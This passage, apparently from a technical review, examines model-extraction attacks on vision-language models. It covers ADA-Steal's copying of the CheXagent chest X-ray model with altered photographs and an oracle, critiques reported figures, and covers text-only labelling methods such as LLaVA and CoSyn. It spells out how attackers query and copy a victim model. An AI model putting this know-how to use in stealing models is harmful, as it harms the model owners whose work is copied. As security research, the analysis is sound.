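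If they did neither, the search that produced the 52.1% was in effect unguided, and the result is due to Stable Diffusion's ability to draw plausible pictures. The paper doesn't report a run without the search, which could test this. When the victim returned probabilities, which made the entropy informative, agreement on house numbers after 2,000 queries was 65.4%.

The figures for DFME are also puzzling. Thesia and Suthar report that it reached 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 queries with hard labels. Truong and colleagues, who invented the method, needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy, even with full probabilities. Accuracy and agreement are different measures, but the victim is right about 95% of the time, so the choice of measure cannot explain a hundredfold difference in queries. Starting the copy from pre-trained weights might account for part of it. Until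 someone resolves the discrepancy, the comparison between DiMEx and DFME deserves little weight. Thesia and Suthar also propose a defence that looks for a steady drift across successive queries.

### What changes when the victim answers in text

Many of the techniques in these attacks depend on a fixed list of classes. StolenLoRA gets its provisional labels from class names. If the victim model writes radiology reports, the prompt "chest X-ray with pneumonia" supplies a diagnosis but not the report the victim would write. Prompt consistency has the same problem because it counts how often the victim returns a particular class. An attacker could use the victim as a classifier by asking it to choose from a list of diseases, but would then copy only that ability.

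Gradient estimates would be less reliable, as they are with hard labels. If the victim returns only text, a tiny change to the image will usually leave the wording unchanged, and a larger change may alter many words at once without revealing much about the gradient's direction. An attacker who sees each token's probability could estimate gradients better, but would still need at least two queries per estimate, each producing a full written answer.

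Methods for obtaining images are easier to carry over from attacks on classifiers, because an attacker can also query a vision-language model with generated images. For medical images, however, these methods are again limited by what the generator has learned. ADA-Steal, which Shen and colleagues used to copy the chest X-ray model, started from non-medical images and had to make up for the missing medical content in another way.

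## How was a chest X-ray model copied without X-rays?

ADA-Steal, named after Adversarial Domain Alignment, alters ordinary photographs until the chest X-ray model describes them more as it would describe X-rays. Shen and colleagues tested it with an attacker who had no X-rays, no medical training and only 1,500 queries. On RadGraph, which scores the clinical content of reports, their copies reached between 74% and 99% of the original model's score. The copies did far worse when a program checked their reports for specific diseases, so whether the attack succeeded depends largely on which score is used.

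### Why photographs draw repetitive reports

The victim model, CheXagent, has eight billion parameters and comes from Stanford University. Chen, Varma and colleagues trained it on about six million questions and answers about chest X-rays (*CheXagent*, 2024). The attackers used a fixed prompt to request the findings section of a report, where a radiologist describes what an X-ray shows. CheXagent wrote this section even for a photograph of a mushroom, but its reports on photographs were repetitive and few mentioned a disease. This is probably because a photograph contains no evidence about anyone's heart or lungs, so the model produces the sentences most common in its training reports.

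Such answers make a poor transfer set. Suppose 95 of 100 stored reports read "The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear." A copy could reach a low training loss by writing those two sentences about every picture, without learning how the victim's answer depends on the image. Orekondy and colleagues had less trouble copying an eye-disease classifier with unrelated photographs, because that classifier returned its probabilities, which can differ even between photographs with the same top answer. CheXagent returned only text, and the attacker did not know its architecture, vocabulary or training data.

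### How the attack works

ADA-Steal starts with 500 photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 mostly everyday categories. The attacker queries the victim $V$ with each photograph $X$ and stores the answers in a transfer set:

$$D = \{(X,\, V(X))\}$$

The copy $C$ then trains on these pairs with the usual loss for generated text.

To make the reports less repetitive, the attacker also uses an *oracle model*, a helper model separate from the victim. Shen and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, a public language model that cannot process images. They asked it for normal and abnormal descriptions of five areas: the airway, breathing, the heart, the diaphragm, and everything else that a chest X-ray might show, such as bones and pacemakers. The attacker assembles a target report $\bar{Y}$ for each photograph from these descriptions. Each description in the target has an 80% chance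 of being abnormal, a 10% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of coming from the copy's own report. If the attacker draws separately for each area, a target contains four abnormal descriptions on average. The published code, Bosch Research's *ADA-Steal*, includes ready-made files of abnormal and normal descriptions, which suggests that the attack reuses one pool of text instead of asking the oracle about each photograph.

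The attacker then looks for a change $\delta$ to the photograph that would bring the victim's report as close as possible to the target:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(V(X+\delta),\, \bar{Y}\big)$$

Solving this directly would take the victim's gradient, which DFME estimates with extra queries. ADA-Steal uses the copy's gradient instead, which costs no queries, and relies on the copy being similar enough to the victim for the same change to work on both. The change comes from the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of making images that mislead a model:

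$$\delta = -\epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{X} L(C(X),\, \bar{Y})\big)$$

The sign of the gradient shows whether raising a pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The main experiments used an $\epsilon$ of 0.2. PyTorch's tutorial on the method shows a picture of a panda altered with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007. If both figures use the same scale of pixel values, the ADA-Steal change is almost 30 times as large. An attacker who only wants informative answers doesn't need to hide the change from a human viewer.

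Finally, the attacker queries the victim with the altered photographs and updates the transfer set:

$$D = \{(X+\delta,\, V(X+\delta))\}$$

The copy trains on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats until the queries run out. Three sets of 500 queries make up the budget of 1,500.

The attacker uses the oracle's text only to decide how to alter the picture. That text never enters the transfer set, so the copy always trains on the victim's own output. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle's descriptions may be inaccurate, since it writes them without seeing any image. An inaccurate description can waste a query, but the training data still records what the victim actually produced in response.

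The minus sign in the formula for $\delta$ is a correction. Shen and colleagues print a plus sign, as does Zhuang (2025) in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, a dissertation by one of the study's two lead authors. A plus sign increases the loss, which suits an attack meant to move a model away from a correct answer, but here it would move the copy's report away from the target. The plus sign may be only a misprint. If the experiments used it, the altered photographs could still have led to more varied reports, but the oracle's text could not have helped in the way Shen and colleagues explain.

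### One photograph through a round

One published example starts with a CIFAR-100 photograph of a mushroom. The attacker sends it to CheXagent, stores the report, and trains the copy on this pair and the other 499. The attacker then assembles a target report, which might include the sentence "The heart is enlarged." The attacker uses the copy to calculate which direction to move each pixel value to make that report more probable, then moves each value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. The attacker sends the altered photograph back to CheXagent, and the new report describes an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The altered photograph and its report become a new training pair.

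The report is medical nonsense, but it accurately records how the victim model, CheXagent, responds to this input. The copy may learn from such pairs of inputs and reports which pixel patterns lead CheXagent to mention an enlarged heart. This helps with real patients only if those patterns share features with the appearance of an enlarged heart on an X-ray.

Shen and colleagues did not test this link directly. They plotted the reports' sentences as points, with similar sentences close together, and found that the altered photographs led to more varied descriptions. They did not report how often the victim's new report contained the findings in the target. The copy might therefore have learned to connect images with diseases, or it might have learned only to write about a wider range of diseases.

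### The main results

The researchers tested the copies on real X-rays from two public collections, using 3,858 test images from MIMIC-CXR and 590 from IU X-Ray. Chen and colleagues had trained CheXagent on other parts of MIMIC-CXR but had deliberately left out IU X-Ray, which they call OpenI.

Three automatic scores compare each generated report with the one a radiologist wrote. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both reports in the same order, allowing gaps. BERTScore compares the words by their vectors, so a synonym can count as a near match. RadGraph extracts clinical terms and the relations between them, for example that an opacity is located in the left lung, and counts how many the two reports share.

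The researchers made two kinds of copy. One started from IDEFICS, a public general-purpose vision-language model with nine billion parameters, and the other from the modified CheXagent with the ordinary Mistral-7B weights. For comparison, they also trained each kind on the reports the victim model wrote for unaltered photographs, following Knockoff Nets.

| Model | ROUGE-L, MIMIC-CXR | BERTScore, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph, MIMIC-CXR | ROUGE-L, IU X-Ray | BERTScore, IU X-Ray | RadGraph, IU X-Ray |
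|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent (victim) | 26.5 | 53.0 | 20.7 | 32.2 | 58.7 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS before the attack | 14.6 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS after Knockoff | 20.2 | 45.3 | 12.5 | 22.9 | 48.1 | 14.0 |
| IDEFICS after ADA-Steal | 23.2 | 49.0 | 15.6 | 29.8 | 52.9 | 19.4 |
| Modified CheXagent before the attack | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Modified CheXagent after Knockoff | 23.2 | 43.7 | 16.3 | 26.1 | 48.3 | 22.0 |
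| Modified CheXagent after ADA-Steal | 24.7 | 44.5 | 18.7 | 26.6 | 52.5 | 25.8 |

ADA-Steal beat Knockoff in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes by less than a point. The table gives one score per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

Using unaltered photographs, Knockoff raised the RadGraph score of IDEFICS on MIMIC-CXR from 0.7 to 12.5, which closed 59% of the gap to the victim. That is better than the paper's argument would suggest, since Shen and colleagues call non-medical images unsuitable for stealing medical models of this kind. The oracle and the altered pictures together added another 3.1 points, so most of the gain came from simply training on the victim's answers, including the repetitive ones.

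All copies scored higher on IU X-Ray than on MIMIC-CXR. Shen and colleagues suggest that IU X-Ray, the smaller collection, is less diverse and therefore easier to imitate. The victim model also scored higher on IU X-Ray, even though it had never trained on it.

The scores measure agreement with radiologists, not with CheXagent. In the dissertation's introduction, Zhuang says ADA-Steal achieves "high-fidelity replication", but neither the paper nor the dissertation chapter reports how often a copy and CheXagent describe the same X-ray in the same way. Some of CheXagent's distinctive errors could have helped to test this. Chen and colleagues observed that it often reports a distance of 3.5 cm, whatever the context. If a copy did the same, it would resemble CheXagent in a way that RadGraph does not measure.

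### What each part of the attack contributes

The researchers ran ADA-Steal on IDEFICS without the oracle. The copy still beat Knockoff on every score, so altering the photographs helps even without new medical text. Adding the oracle improved the results further. The researchers did not try random changes of the same size, so it is unclear whether the calculated direction of the change matters or whether any strong disturbance makes the victim's reports more varied.

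Replacing Zephyr-7B with GPT-4 as the oracle improved the results on both collections, which Shen and colleagues attribute to GPT-4's greater capability. They also used GPT-4 as a judge, giving it the radiologist's report and the reports of two copies and telling it to ignore length and style. It chose the reports of copies from the full attack more often than those of copies from Knockoff or from the run without the oracle. This supports the ranking of the attacks but does not show that any report was good enough to use.

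The scores also depended on the size of the change, generally rising and then falling as $\epsilon$ increased from 0.05 to 0.3. The researchers suggest that a very small change leaves the photograph almost as uninformative as before, while a very large one pushes it outside the range of images that the models can handle. No single value was best in every test. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the IDEFICS copy's RadGraph score from 14.1 to 15.6 on MIMIC-CXR but lowered it from 22.3 to 19.4 on IU X-Ray. An attacker without X-rays could not make this comparison, because the scores come from tests on X-rays. But values between 0.05 and 0.2 all worked fairly well, so a reasonable guess might be enough.

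The researchers repeated the attack on IDEFICS with an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, replacing some or all of the starting photographs with real X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR training set or with random noise.

| Starting images | ROUGE-L, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph, MIMIC-CXR | ROUGE-L, IU X-Ray | RadGraph, IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (IDEFICS before the attack) | 14.6 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 21.4 | 14.1 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
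| 90% photographs, 10% X-rays | 24.1 | 15.5 | 27.4 | 21.1 |
| Half photographs, half X-rays | 20.4 | 10.2 | 21.0 | 9.5 |
| X-rays only | 18.7 | 7.9 | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| Random noise | 7.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 |

The copy trained on random noise performed worse than the untrained IDEFICS. This fits Truong and colleagues' view that suitable images matter more when the victim's task is complex. Shen and colleagues point out that noise is varied but unrelated to medicine. CIFAR-100 photographs are also unrelated to medicine, so a fuller explanation is probably that photographs have edges, shapes and shading that an image encoder can process meaningfully.

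Real X-rays scored much lower than photographs as a starting point, although Shen and colleagues had included them as an upper limit on what the attack could achieve. They attribute this to the alterations, which they say distort real X-rays and make them less like the images the victim model was trained on. The MIMIC-CXR scores fell steadily as the share of X-rays grew from 10% to 100%, which is consistent with this explanation.

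The table does not show that photographs are better queries than X-rays, because the X-rays were altered in the same way as the photographs. No run tested what an attacker who owned X-rays would try first, which is to send them unaltered and train on the answers. Until someone reports such a run, we won't know how much the lack of medical images hurts the attacker.

### Do the copies recognise disease?

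Chest X-ray researchers often check reports with CheXbert, a program that labels 14 observations in a report, most of them diseases. Shen and colleagues ran it on the MIMIC-CXR reports but left the result out of their main comparison and discussed it in an appendix. Judging by the RadGraph scores reported with that result, the copies were the ones built on IDEFICS.

The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures of error. *Precision* is the share of the reports mentioning a disease that are right to do so. *Recall* is the share of the actual cases that the reports mention. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

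$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For comparison, the researchers also scored texts unrelated to radiology, including film reviews, empty reports and reports containing only the word "The", repeated. The last column of the table shows the score a model would get if it ignored the X-rays and reported the observation in every case. Its precision would equal the share of test reports with the observation, and its recall would be 100%.

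| Observation | Test reports with it | Victim | Knockoff copy | ADA-Steal copy | Repeated "The" | Reporting it every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | 1,373 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 52.5 |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 1,596 | 65.4 | 7.0 | 18.4 | 2.2 | 58.5 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 893 | 55.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 100 | 27.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
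| Tubes, pacemakers and other devices | 1,332 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Micro-average, all 14 | – | 43.2 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 17.1 | – |
| Macro-average, all 14 | – | 28.6 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 4.7 | – |

The macro-average gives each of the 14 observations equal weight, while the micro-average pools the individual labels, so common observations count for more. ADA-Steal has a better macro-average than Knockoff but a worse micro-average, and repeating the word "The" gives a better micro-average than either copy.

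Shen and colleagues rejected CheXbert because it assigns labels even to text with no medical content. It gave the repeated "The" and the empty reports an accuracy of 28.0%, higher than the 23.5% for the ADA-Steal copy. The researchers attribute this to the small number of possible labels and the uneven mix of cases in the test set, and conclude that CheXbert is unreliable for text unlike the reports it normally processes.

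The averages are misleading. The score of 51.3 for devices in the table is exactly what a text would get if CheXbert found a device in every report, which it appears to do whenever the report is a string of "The". Devices are common in the test set, so this mistake produces most of the micro-average of 17.1.

But the mistake does not affect the scores for the main diseases, since repeating "The" scored 0.0 on pleural effusion and 2.2 on an enlarged heart. The copies also write in the style of radiology reports, which are much closer than film reviews to the text CheXbert was built for. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024), a later study of a retrained CheXagent, still used CheXbert alongside RadGraph and BERTScore. The flaw is a good reason to distrust the averages, but a weak reason to ignore a 49-point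 gap on pleural effusion.

The ADA-Steal copy's scores of 20.2 and 18.4 do not show that it recognises either condition. Suppose a model ignores the X-ray and mentions pleural effusion at random in a share $q$ of its reports. If a share $p$ of patients have the condition, its precision is about $p$ and its recall about $q$, which gives

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

In the test set $p$ is 0.356, so random mentions in 14% of reports would score about 20.2. Random mentions of an enlarged heart in 12% of reports would score about 18.4. The copy may do better than chance, but these figures are not enough to show that it does. The victim's scores of 69.3 and 65.4, however, are higher than the expected score for random mentions at any rate.

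The copy also misses most of what it should report. Its average recall over the 14 observations was 5.2%, compared with 31.1% for the victim and 8.4% for the Knockoff copy. The attack seems to have made the copy worse at reporting devices. Its score was 0.3, down from the Knockoff copy's 37.5, even though the attacker had asked the oracle about tubes and pacemakers. Some of that 37.5 may come from the same mistake that benefited the repeated "The", so it is hard to tell how much ability the copy lost.

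The Knockoff copy scored 0.0 on pleural effusion and 7.0 on an enlarged heart, but it still reached 60% of the victim's RadGraph score. A report can therefore earn much of that score without identifying the main diseases, probably because RadGraph also counts normal anatomy and correct statements that a disease is absent. A fixed report describing a healthy chest would be a better baseline than the word "The". Shen and colleagues do not give the RadGraph score for such a report. If it were near 12, that would mean Knockoff had taught the copy little beyond standard phrases.

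Other models' scores support this reading. Chen and colleagues tested several medical models on MIMIC-CXR and found RadGraph scores of 11.2 for XrayGPT and 10.9 for RadFM, both trained on medical images. Their score for CheXagent was 18.6, slightly below the 20.7 in the attack study, so the two studies' scores are only roughly comparable. Still, in the attack study, an IDEFICS copy trained on reports about unaltered photographs scored 12.5. The copy is unlikely to be better at interpreting X-rays than models built for the purpose, and more probably learned from CheXagent how MIMIC-CXR reports usually sound.

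### What the copies knew before the attack

The modified CheXagent nearly matched the victim on IU X-Ray, with a RadGraph score of 25.8 against 26.1. CheXagent has an image encoder, a language model and a small network that connects the two. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder and the connecting network on X-rays paired with reports from MIMIC-CXR and two other medical collections. Shen and colleagues describe replacing only the language model, so the copy appears to have kept the two parts already trained on X-rays.

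If so, the copy could already turn an X-ray into useful vectors, and had learned this partly from the collection used in the main test. Its RadGraph scores of 0.6 and 0.5 before the attack are consistent with this, because the connecting network had learned to supply vectors to a different language model, and the ordinary Mistral-7B may have been unable to use them. Training on the victim's reports could then have fixed this mismatch without teaching the copy much about X-rays.

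An attacker in this position would need parts of the victim, but the study assumes that the attacker has no medical data and knows nothing about the victim's architecture. An attacker could have those parts if the victim is built on a public medical model, but the result does not show that photographs alone can produce a copy as good as the victim. IDEFICS is the fairer test of that claim, and it reached 75% of the victim's RadGraph score on MIMIC-CXR and 74% on IU X-Ray.

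The researchers also attacked a second model, Med-Flamingo, a medical vision-language model designed to work from a few examples in the prompt. The IDEFICS copy scored higher than Med-Flamingo on two of the three measures.

| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Flamingo (victim) | 12.8 | 20.9 | 2.7 |
| IDEFICS before the attack | 14.6 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| IDEFICS after Knockoff | 16.8 | 22.2 | 0.9 |
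| IDEFICS after ADA-Steal | 17.2 | 23.4 | 1.2 |

This experiment cannot show whether ADA-Steal would work on a second capable model, although Shen and colleagues present it as evidence that the attack works on other victims. Med-Flamingo writes poor reports, so a copy can learn little from it. Chen and colleagues gave it a RadGraph score of 2.2 on MIMIC-CXR, and *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) lists its exact-match score as zero on a standard set of radiology questions when the prompt contained no examples. IDEFICS already had a higher ROUGE-L score than Med-Flamingo before the first query, and the copy's RadGraph score of 1.2 is close to zero.

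CheXagent itself was also well short of a radiologist. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, five radiologists rated physicians' findings sections for 20 cases higher than CheXagent's. A copy that reaches three quarters of CheXagent's RadGraph score is therefore a modest achievement in clinical terms. The victim model in the extraction experiments always gave the same answer to the same query. Shen and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to attacking models whose answers vary, but they did not try it.

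## Can a model that sees only text supply the labels?

A text-only language model can't write a useful label for an image without information about that image. It can produce a plausible chest X-ray report, but the report isn't based on a particular patient's X-ray, and a copy trained on such reports learns to ignore the X-ray. Text-only models can still help if they receive information about the image or if the image is generated from text they wrote. Most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary training, where developers build a model for their own use. Only ADA-Steal, which targeted a chest X-ray model, and StolenLoRA, which targeted image classifiers, tested extraction.

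### Why blind labels teach a copy to ignore the image

Let $x$ be an image, $t$ a prompt and $y$ a label, which may be a whole report. The copy gives the label a probability $q(y \mid x,t)$, and training reduces the average cross-entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[-\sum_y p(y\mid x,t)\,\ln q(y\mid x,t)\Big]$$

Here $p(y \mid x,t)$ is how often the labelling model writes $y$ for that image and prompt. If the labelling model has no information about the image, the label is independent of the image given the prompt, so $p(y \mid x,t) = p(y \mid t)$. The expression in brackets then splits into two parts:

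$$-\sum_y p(y\mid t)\ln p(y\mid t)\;+\;\sum_y p(y\mid t)\ln\frac{p(y\mid t)}{q(y\mid x,t)}$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the copy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when $q(y \mid x,t) = p(y \mid t)$. The best-fitting copy therefore gives the same probabilities for every image for a given text $t$.

Suppose a text-only model writes reports for a set of X-rays without any information about them, and 80% of the reports mention an enlarged heart. An attacker who trained on ADA-Steal's target texts instead of CheXagent's answers would be using similar labels. If a copy trained on these reports gives the finding a probability $q$, its average loss is $-(0.8\ln q + 0.2\ln(1-q))$. This is smallest at $q = 0.8$, where it equals 0.500, whether the patient is sick or healthy.

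Suppose the copy could already recognise an enlarged heart, and gave the finding a probability of 0.95 for sick patients and 0.65 for healthy ones. With equal numbers of each, its average loss would be 0.597. Training would push both probabilities towards 0.8 and remove a correct distinction. The copy would then report an enlarged heart in 80% of both sick and healthy patients if it chose words in proportion to their probabilities, and in every patient if it always chose the most likely words.

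An F1 score can hide this failure. About 41% of the MIMIC-CXR test reports mention an enlarged heart, so a copy that ignored the image and mentioned the condition at random in 80% of its reports would score about 54.5, compared with 18.4 for the ADA-Steal copy. Among 100 patients, it would correctly report the condition in about 33 of the 41 who have it and wrongly report it in about 47 of the 59 who don't.

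The derivation describes the best fit to unlimited data. A real copy, trained on limited data, may memorise which report went with which training image, but this won't help with a new patient. Text from a model that can't see the images can also teach the copy the format and vocabulary of a report, which may be enough to raise some scores.

The prompt can also reveal part of the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science problems. It correctly answered 70.75% of the questions that came with an image, without seeing the images. The researchers' own vision-language model, LLaVA, reached 88.00%. Other tests depend much more on the image. According to *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026), the later model LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.5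 on the English version of MMBench with the images and 19.5 without them.

Researchers have turned the same reasoning into a way of checking training data. *DICS* (2026) scores an example by how much the image improves a model's prediction of the answer:

$$\exp\big(L(y\mid t) - L(y\mid t,x)\big)$$

The losses $L$ are averages over the answer's words, weighted by part of speech. If the image lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.10, the score is about 1.49. If the labels are blind and the model is perfectly fitted, the score is 1, because the image makes no difference. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) proposes a similar measure and hypothesizes that training sets contain many examples that barely need the image, and that these are a major reason why vision-language models rely too heavily on text.

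### Using text to choose the queries

ADA-Steal avoids the problem by using its text-only oracle only to steer the queries and taking the labels from CheXagent, the victim model. Each label can therefore contain information about the altered image, but only what CheXagent includes in its answer. The attacker also has to pay for a query for every training pair. Against a vision-language model, this approach has produced copies with fairly high report scores but little sign of recognising disease.

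When a text-only model writes the labels, the copy learns from that model instead of from the victim. The copy may become more accurate, but the labels contain no information about the victim's mistakes. The text-only model could also be the victim. LLaVA was trained on GPT-4's answers, and the later Vision-R1 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, although neither teacher could process the images. A company that sells access only to a text model could therefore find its model's abilities in someone else's multimodal model.

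### Generating the image from the text

An attacker can write the text first and have an image generator illustrate it. StolenLoRA gets its provisional labels this way, using the class name in the prompt as the label. But the image may not show everything the text describes. If the text mentions three red cups and the generator draws two, the copied model learns from an image and label that don't match.

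Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Printed Image*, measured this problem in ordinary training. They took seven sets of questions about images, had a vision-language model describe each image, and gave the descriptions to Stable Diffusion XL. In a separate run, the same vision-language model estimated the probability that each picture was relevant to its question and answer. The average was 70.1% for the real images and 32.5% for the generated ones. The estimate fell from 69.3% to 54.4% for everyday photographs with questions that require outside knowledge (OK-VQA), and from 79.2% to 20.8% for charts. A diffusion model can draw something that looks like a bar chart but has the wrong bars or numbers.

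Training on the generated pictures raised the average score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 39.9 to 48.4, compared with 55.6 for the real images. The average for Qwen2.5-VL, a stronger model that could already read charts and documents well, rose from 69.8 to 72.5, but its score fell from 83.3 to 70.1 on charts and from 94.4 to 79.8 on scanned documents. For the simpler task of listing the objects in a photograph, *Text to Image for Multi-Label Image Recognition with Joint Prompt-Adapter Learning* (2025) reports that generated images are very important when real training images are missing, because what a model learns from captions alone transfers poorly to images.

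An attacker without images couldn't repeat the main experiment, because the descriptions came from a model that had seen the real image, the question and the correct answer. In a smaller experiment closer to an attacker's position, Yamabe and colleagues kept 1% of the original data and showed GPT-4o-mini eight examples at a time, each with a question, an answer and a description. The model then wrote new examples without any image. With Stable Diffusion pictures for the new examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 49.9 to 52.0 on OK-VQA but fell from 66.1 to 64.0 on ScienceQA.

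The researchers conclude that models trained on this mixture outperform the untrained ones, but both LLaVA models did slightly worse on ScienceQA with every version of the new data. They give no result for training on the 1% alone, so some of the gains elsewhere may come from the original examples. They do report results for training on the full original data set alone. Compared with that, adding the generated examples and their pictures raised ScienceQA scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points and changed OK-VQA scores by between −1.1 and +0.5 points.

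### Drawing the image with code

A program draws more reliably than a diffusion model. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, present a system called CoSyn that makes charts, documents, diagrams and other images with code. It starts from a short request such as "book covers" and works in four steps:

1. A language model invents a topic, prompted with a one-sentence description of an imaginary person so that the topics vary.
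2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the content, such as the figures for a chart.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the content into code, and a program runs the code to draw the image.
4. GPT-4o-mini reads the code, without the image, and writes questions, explanations and answers.

With $s$ for the request, $c$ for the code, $x$ for the image and $y$ for the question and answer, the process is

$$P(c,x,y\mid s) = P(c\mid s)\,P(x\mid c)\,P(y\mid c)$$

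The language model can label an image it never sees because the label and the image both come from the same code. If the code draws a bar at 120 for Monday's coffee sales, GPT-4o-mini can find 120 in the code and ask about it. The code contains the exact plotted values, which a caption of the finished chart might not.

However, the answers are not guaranteed to be right. GPT-4o-mini could miscalculate an average, or write a question about a label that another part of the chart covers. Yang and colleagues describe the answers as exact only for a separate set of training examples, which teach a model to point at things. For these, the language model edits the code to draw a dot on the object, and a program reads the dot's coordinates from the pixels. The coordinates are exact for the dot, but the language model could have put the dot in the wrong place.

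CoSyn produced 400,000 images with 2.7 million lines of training text. A model trained on these and about a million images from other public data sets averaged 74.7 on seven tests of reading charts, documents and screens, without using any of the tests' own training data. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model from 2023, averaged 72.8. The CoSyn images seem to account for most of the model's performance. Without them, it scored 14.1 points below GPT-4V, and with the CoSyn images alone it roughly matched GPT-4V. Adding the tests' own training data raised the average to 80.9.

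The pointing examples were efficient too. A model trained on 65,000 CoSyn images clicked on the right part of a screenshot 68.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% for one trained on 155,000 human-annotated images. Combining the two sets raised accuracy to 74.9%.

The CoSyn study was about ordinary training and did not try to copy a victim. An attacker could adapt the method by sending the drawn images to a victim and recording its answers. Because the content of each image is known, the attacker could also see where the victim was wrong, which might be useful for studying its errors. But the approach suits images that people normally make with software, such as receipts. Code can't easily draw a convincing X-ray of a diseased lung. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised fields may need expert knowledge and extra work on the drawing tools, and that artificial images may miss some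 of the complexity of real ones.

### Describing a real image in words

If an attacker has real images, a text-only model can label them from descriptions. The best-known early example is LLaVA, whose developers started with photographs from COCO, a public collection that includes captions and boxes marking where objects are. For one photograph, they gave text-only GPT-4 five captions about people packing luggage into an SUV in a car park, along with the coordinates of the people, backpacks and suitcases. GPT-4 wrote a conversation about the photograph, a detailed description, and a reasoning question about what challenges the people faced. The developers then paired this text with the photograph itself.

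They collected 158,000 examples this way: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. GPT-4 wrote as if it could see the photograph, but its only information about the image came from the captions and boxes. The boxes gave the positions of objects, which captions often leave out. GPT-4 had no reliable access to small print, textures, facial expressions or anything else the annotators had not recorded.

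Information theory makes this limit precise. Let $I(Y;X\mid T)$ be the information that a label $Y$ carries about the image $X$ given the prompt $T$, which equals the amount by which seeing the image can reduce the best possible loss. For blind labels it is zero. If the labelling model works only from a description $D$ and the prompt, then

$$I(Y;X\mid T)\;\le\;I(D;X\mid T)$$

The label can't contain more information about the image than the description does. A language model can draw conclusions from the description or add general knowledge, but any further visual detail is a guess. A copy may learn these guesses as facts, or learn to add plausible details of its own.

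LLaVA scored 85.1% as high as text-only GPT-4 on 90 questions about 30 COCO photographs, up from 21.5% before this training. The comparison favours LLaVA, because the same pipeline wrote the questions and the judge was also text-only GPT-4. The judge could check answers only against the captions and bounding boxes, so it had little basis for penalising invented details. Before this training, the model had already learned to connect images to words from 595,000 captioned pictures, so much of the improvement may come from learning how to answer questions properly rather than from better image recognition.

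On a harder set of 24 varied images with detailed descriptions written by people, LLaVA scored 67.3%. Liu and colleagues report that when they asked about a fridge containing strawberries and yogurt, LLaVA wrongly said it contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt. They suggest that LLaVA sometimes treats an image as a collection of separate patches.

*To See is to Believe* (2023) criticised labels derived from descriptions for limiting how well a model understands fine visual detail. It used GPT-4V, which could see the images, to write new labels. Capable vision-language models are now easy to find, so a text-only model is worth using mainly when it does something better than they do.

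In early 2025, Huang, Jia and colleagues tried to give a vision-language model the long step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model that often checks and corrects its own work (*Vision-R1*, 2025). They first gave a vision-language model an image, a question and the correct answer, and it wrote a description with some reasoning. They then gave this text back to a vision-language model with the image and question, and asked for a fuller description with every detail needed to answer. DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem from that description. The researchers kept its reasoning only if it reached the correct answer, removed inconsistent examples, and paired the rest with the original images.

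The second description was meant to recover visual details that an ordinary caption would omit. Filtering by the final answer also removes many cases where an important detail was missing. But a correct final answer doesn't show that each step of the reasoning was sound, and the description may have given away the answer, since the model that wrote the first draft had access to it. The filter also requires correct answers, which an attacker may not have. An attacker could use the victim's answers instead, but the filter would then keep any reasoning that reaches the victim's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

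Training on the 200,000 examples raised the scores of Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion parameters, from 48.6 to 62.7 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, and from 4.1 to 26.1 on the harder MM-Math. The same examples lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on three mathematics tests from 49.6 to 44.5. Its answers became very long, and Huang and colleagues found that most of the correct answers were among the shorter ones.

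They then trained the Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in the right format and limiting the length of its reasoning at first. Its average score rose to 55.4. The same reinforcement learning without the DeepSeek-R1 examples reached only 51.8, so the examples did help in the end. The researchers built Vision-R1 to reason better and did not measure how closely it imitated DeepSeek-R1.

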